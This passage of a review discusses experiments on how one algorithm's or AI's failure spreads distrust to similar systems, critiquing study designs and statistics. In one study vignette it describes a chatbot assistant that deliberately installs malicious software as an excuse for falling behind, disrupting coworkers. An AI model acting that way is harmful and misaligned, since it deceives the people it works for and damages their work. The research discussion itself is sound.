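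Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalize more from an algorithm's errors than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike. The 502 participants first read that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. They then read that most of the calculations made by either Michigan's algorithm or a person employed there were wrong. Participants again expected more errors from another algorithm (5.44) than from another person (4.77). They also rated algorithms as more alike (5.60) than people doing the same work (4.46). In a mediation analysis, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms did not significantly affect the gap.

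However, participants answered the questions about similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail. Someone who had just predicted another failure might have said that algorithms are alike to justify the prediction.

A further study avoids this problem by changing perceived similarity directly. Some of its 403 participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. This lowered the expected errors of another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64 (p = .001). The ratings for people were 4.39 and 4.45, so the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 to 0.19. Longoni and colleagues say that the information eliminated algorithmic transference. The remaining gap was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a gap as large as the one in the home care study is still possible. Participants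 might also have guessed why they were given the information, because the question about another algorithm came straight after it.

### Similarity or aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, particularly after seeing them make mistakes. Longoni and colleagues distinguish it from transference, which concerns what people infer about a different algorithm. They argue that people who simply disliked algorithms, or held them to higher standards, would expect many errors whether or not the algorithms were alike. The contractor study is good evidence that aversion isn't the whole explanation, because a few sentences about differences between algorithms removed most of the gap.

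Other results are more compatible with aversion to algorithms. In a study of 400 participants, the gap between algorithms and people was larger among those less comfortable with new technology, and it was significant only for those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on discomfort (the average was 3.4). Uneasy people may generalise more from a failure, as Longoni and colleagues suggest, but they may also have expected more errors from algorithms before they read about the failure.

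Three more studies asked people whether they would apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection if they needed it. Participants were less willing to apply when they had read about a faulty algorithm and their own state used an algorithm than when a person took the algorithm's place in both the article and the question. Expected errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of this difference, so some people may have wanted a human to handle their case regardless of accuracy.

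In the one study that asked directly about trust, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person working for a county police department had failed to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if it used an algorithm, or a person, for such work. Average trust was 2.52 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person. Expected errors again explained only about a quarter of the gap (0.36 of 1.50 points). The study had no group that read about no failure, so we can't tell how much of the rest existed beforehand.

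Human oversight seemed to reduce the effect. After reading about a faulty algorithm in Michigan, people expected more errors in Ohio if an algorithm made the final decision there (5.39) than if it only assisted a person who did (4.30). The rating was 4.60 for a person working alone, among participants who had read about a person's failure. Longoni and colleagues think people stop seeing an algorithm as part of a separate group when it works with a human. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, in which case they may not have trusted the algorithm itself any more.

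News of success could help to distinguish the explanation based on similarity from the one based on aversion. If Michigan's algorithm had been wrong in only 10% of cases, the formula would give an estimated error rate of 24% for Arkansas's algorithm. After equally good news about a person in Michigan, the estimate for a person in Arkansas would be 35%. Good news, like bad news, should therefore spread further between algorithms than between people, which aversion gives no reason to expect. Longoni and colleagues described only failures, so they did not test this.

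Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each of their four experiments, run in different settings, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The results suggest that they did so because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. The experiments give the basic pattern important support from outside Longoni and colleagues' studies, but comparing AI errors only with human errors cannot show how much either changed people's expectations.

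Someone who believes an AI cannot learn would expect it to repeat its error, but she would expect a different AI to make that error only if she thought it had the same weakness. Perceived inflexibility and perceived similarity are therefore compatible explanations, but they suggest different remedies. An agency should explain how its system differs from the one that failed if perceived similarity matters most, or how its developers found and corrected the same kind of fault if perceived inflexibility does.

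### When one AI behaves immorally

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examines moral failures and includes the comparison missing from the government studies. In the first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant in a workplace. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the neutral version, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure.

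Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to act immorally. One item was about doing something illegal even if an authority figure had forbidden it. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who participants rated | After neutral action | After immoral action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
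| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

Both differences were significant (p < .001), so one assistant's behaviour affected people's view of the whole group. The difference was larger for chatbots, but not significantly so (p = .07). Manoli and colleagues conclude that the moral judgement spread equally in both cases, but a p-value of .07 is weak evidence of equality, and the effect may have been somewhat larger for chatbots.

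The ratings of the individual assistants complicate the comparison. The immoral action raised them by 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. The group rating therefore changed about 63% as much as the individual rating for chatbots, and 31% as much for humans. By this measure, judgement of one assistant affected judgement of its group about twice as much for chatbots as for humans. But the paper's text describes the individual chatbot's rating as rising more than the human's, which contradicts the paper's averages, so the percentages may be wrong.

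The second experiment, with 684 participants, made the assistant less typical of the group by naming it Ezal and having participants rate AIs and humans in general. An immoral act by the AI still worsened people's moral judgements of all AIs, but an immoral act by the human did not worsen their judgements of all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans.

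Familiarity could also explain it. People have met thousands of humans, so one more should hardly change their opinion of humanity, much as one error hardly changed the skipper Kofi's firmly held trust. Most people know much less about AIs, so they could change their opinion of AIs more even if they thought AIs varied as much as humans do. Comparing AIs with an unfamiliar group of humans would help separate the effects of familiarity and perceived similarity.

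These results concern morality, and people can trust the competence of an agent they consider immoral. A person might think AIs are likely to cheat and still expect them to do arithmetic correctly. But someone who thinks an AI might sabotage her work has a reason not to trust it, however competent it is.

### When the human makes the error

An AI may be present when something goes wrong without having caused it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. In some conditions the adviser failed to notice an invalid choice, but everyone received a valid schedule in the end.

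The adviser's errors lowered people's trust in the adviser and made them less willing to use that adviser again, even though the errors did no lasting harm. Trust in the AI stayed comparatively stable and did not rise significantly when the AI corrected an error. The AI's involvement also did not significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a medical setting. Their 166 participants imagined being patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. If the technician made a mistake, reference material or an AI helped to correct it. The researchers combined these results with those from the course-planning study, for a total of 323 participants, so the combined analysis is not independent confirmation of the earlier findings. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert that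 were used in both studies, but again had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI. Trust in the human and AI as a team did not change significantly.

A small change in trust in the AI could have gone unnoticed. Only people who saw an AI could rate it, which would be about 215 of the 323 if the conditions were equal in size. Comparing two equal halves of that group gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, roughly the size of the gap in the home care study.

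These experiments do not contradict algorithmic transference, because the AI made no mistakes. They show that an error in a shared task need not lower trust in every person and system involved, at least when users can see who made it. Similarly, some people show component-specific trust, judging each aid in a system separately. Neither experiment measured trust in other advisers or technicians, so they cannot show whether one human expert's error lowers trust in other experts.

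The AI may have gained little trust because correcting one error is modest evidence of ability. Single successes raised trust only slightly in the picture-recognition experiment too. Participants may also have assumed that a program could check a course schedule.

In the medical experiment, participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. They may have seen asking for help as a sign of low skill and automatic monitoring as normal practice. This effect did not appear in the course-planning study.

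### General trust or trust in a class

In the government studies, participants mostly answered questions about another algorithm doing the same job in another state. Their answers are therefore best understood as expectations about a system they had never seen, based on their view of a class of systems. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, this is close to initial learned trust. Nobody asked whether the articles also made participants warier of autopilots, cash machines or automatic pumps, which we would expect if the articles had lowered general trust in automation.

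The study with the contractors is another reason to doubt that general trust changed. If the news had lowered people's trust in automation as a whole, telling them that states' algorithms differ should not have brought their expectations back almost to the level for humans. This effect would make sense if people had been judging the algorithms as a group and assuming they were alike.

Manoli and colleagues' second experiment covered a much wider class, AIs in general, but it measured moral judgements rather than trust. Also, many automated machines are not AI in the sense that participants probably had in mind. To detect a change in general trust, researchers would need to give people a questionnaire on propensity to trust automation before and after they learned of a failure, and compare their answers with those of people who learned of none.

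These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that trust in automated vehicles held steady after one car gave wrong explanations. That experiment compared the same people's answers before and after the errors. Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with humans, so they could have found a gap even if trust in algorithms had not fallen. The articles also described failures that deprived people of care or money.

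Reading about a failure also leaves a person with far more epistemic uncertainty than using a system does. Participants knew only what kind of algorithm Kentucky had, so they had little to base an answer on besides the article about Arkansas. The failure therefore probably had as much influence as it could. Descriptions of arrow-judging algorithms and automated cars lost most of their influence once people saw the systems perform.

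Most participants also answered within minutes of reading, and the researchers did not ask them again later, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. Someone in Kentucky who received correct payments for a year would have good evidence of her own and might stop thinking about what happened in Arkansas. But the studies of willingness to apply suggest that some people would be less likely to claim at all, and those who didn't claim would never get that evidence.
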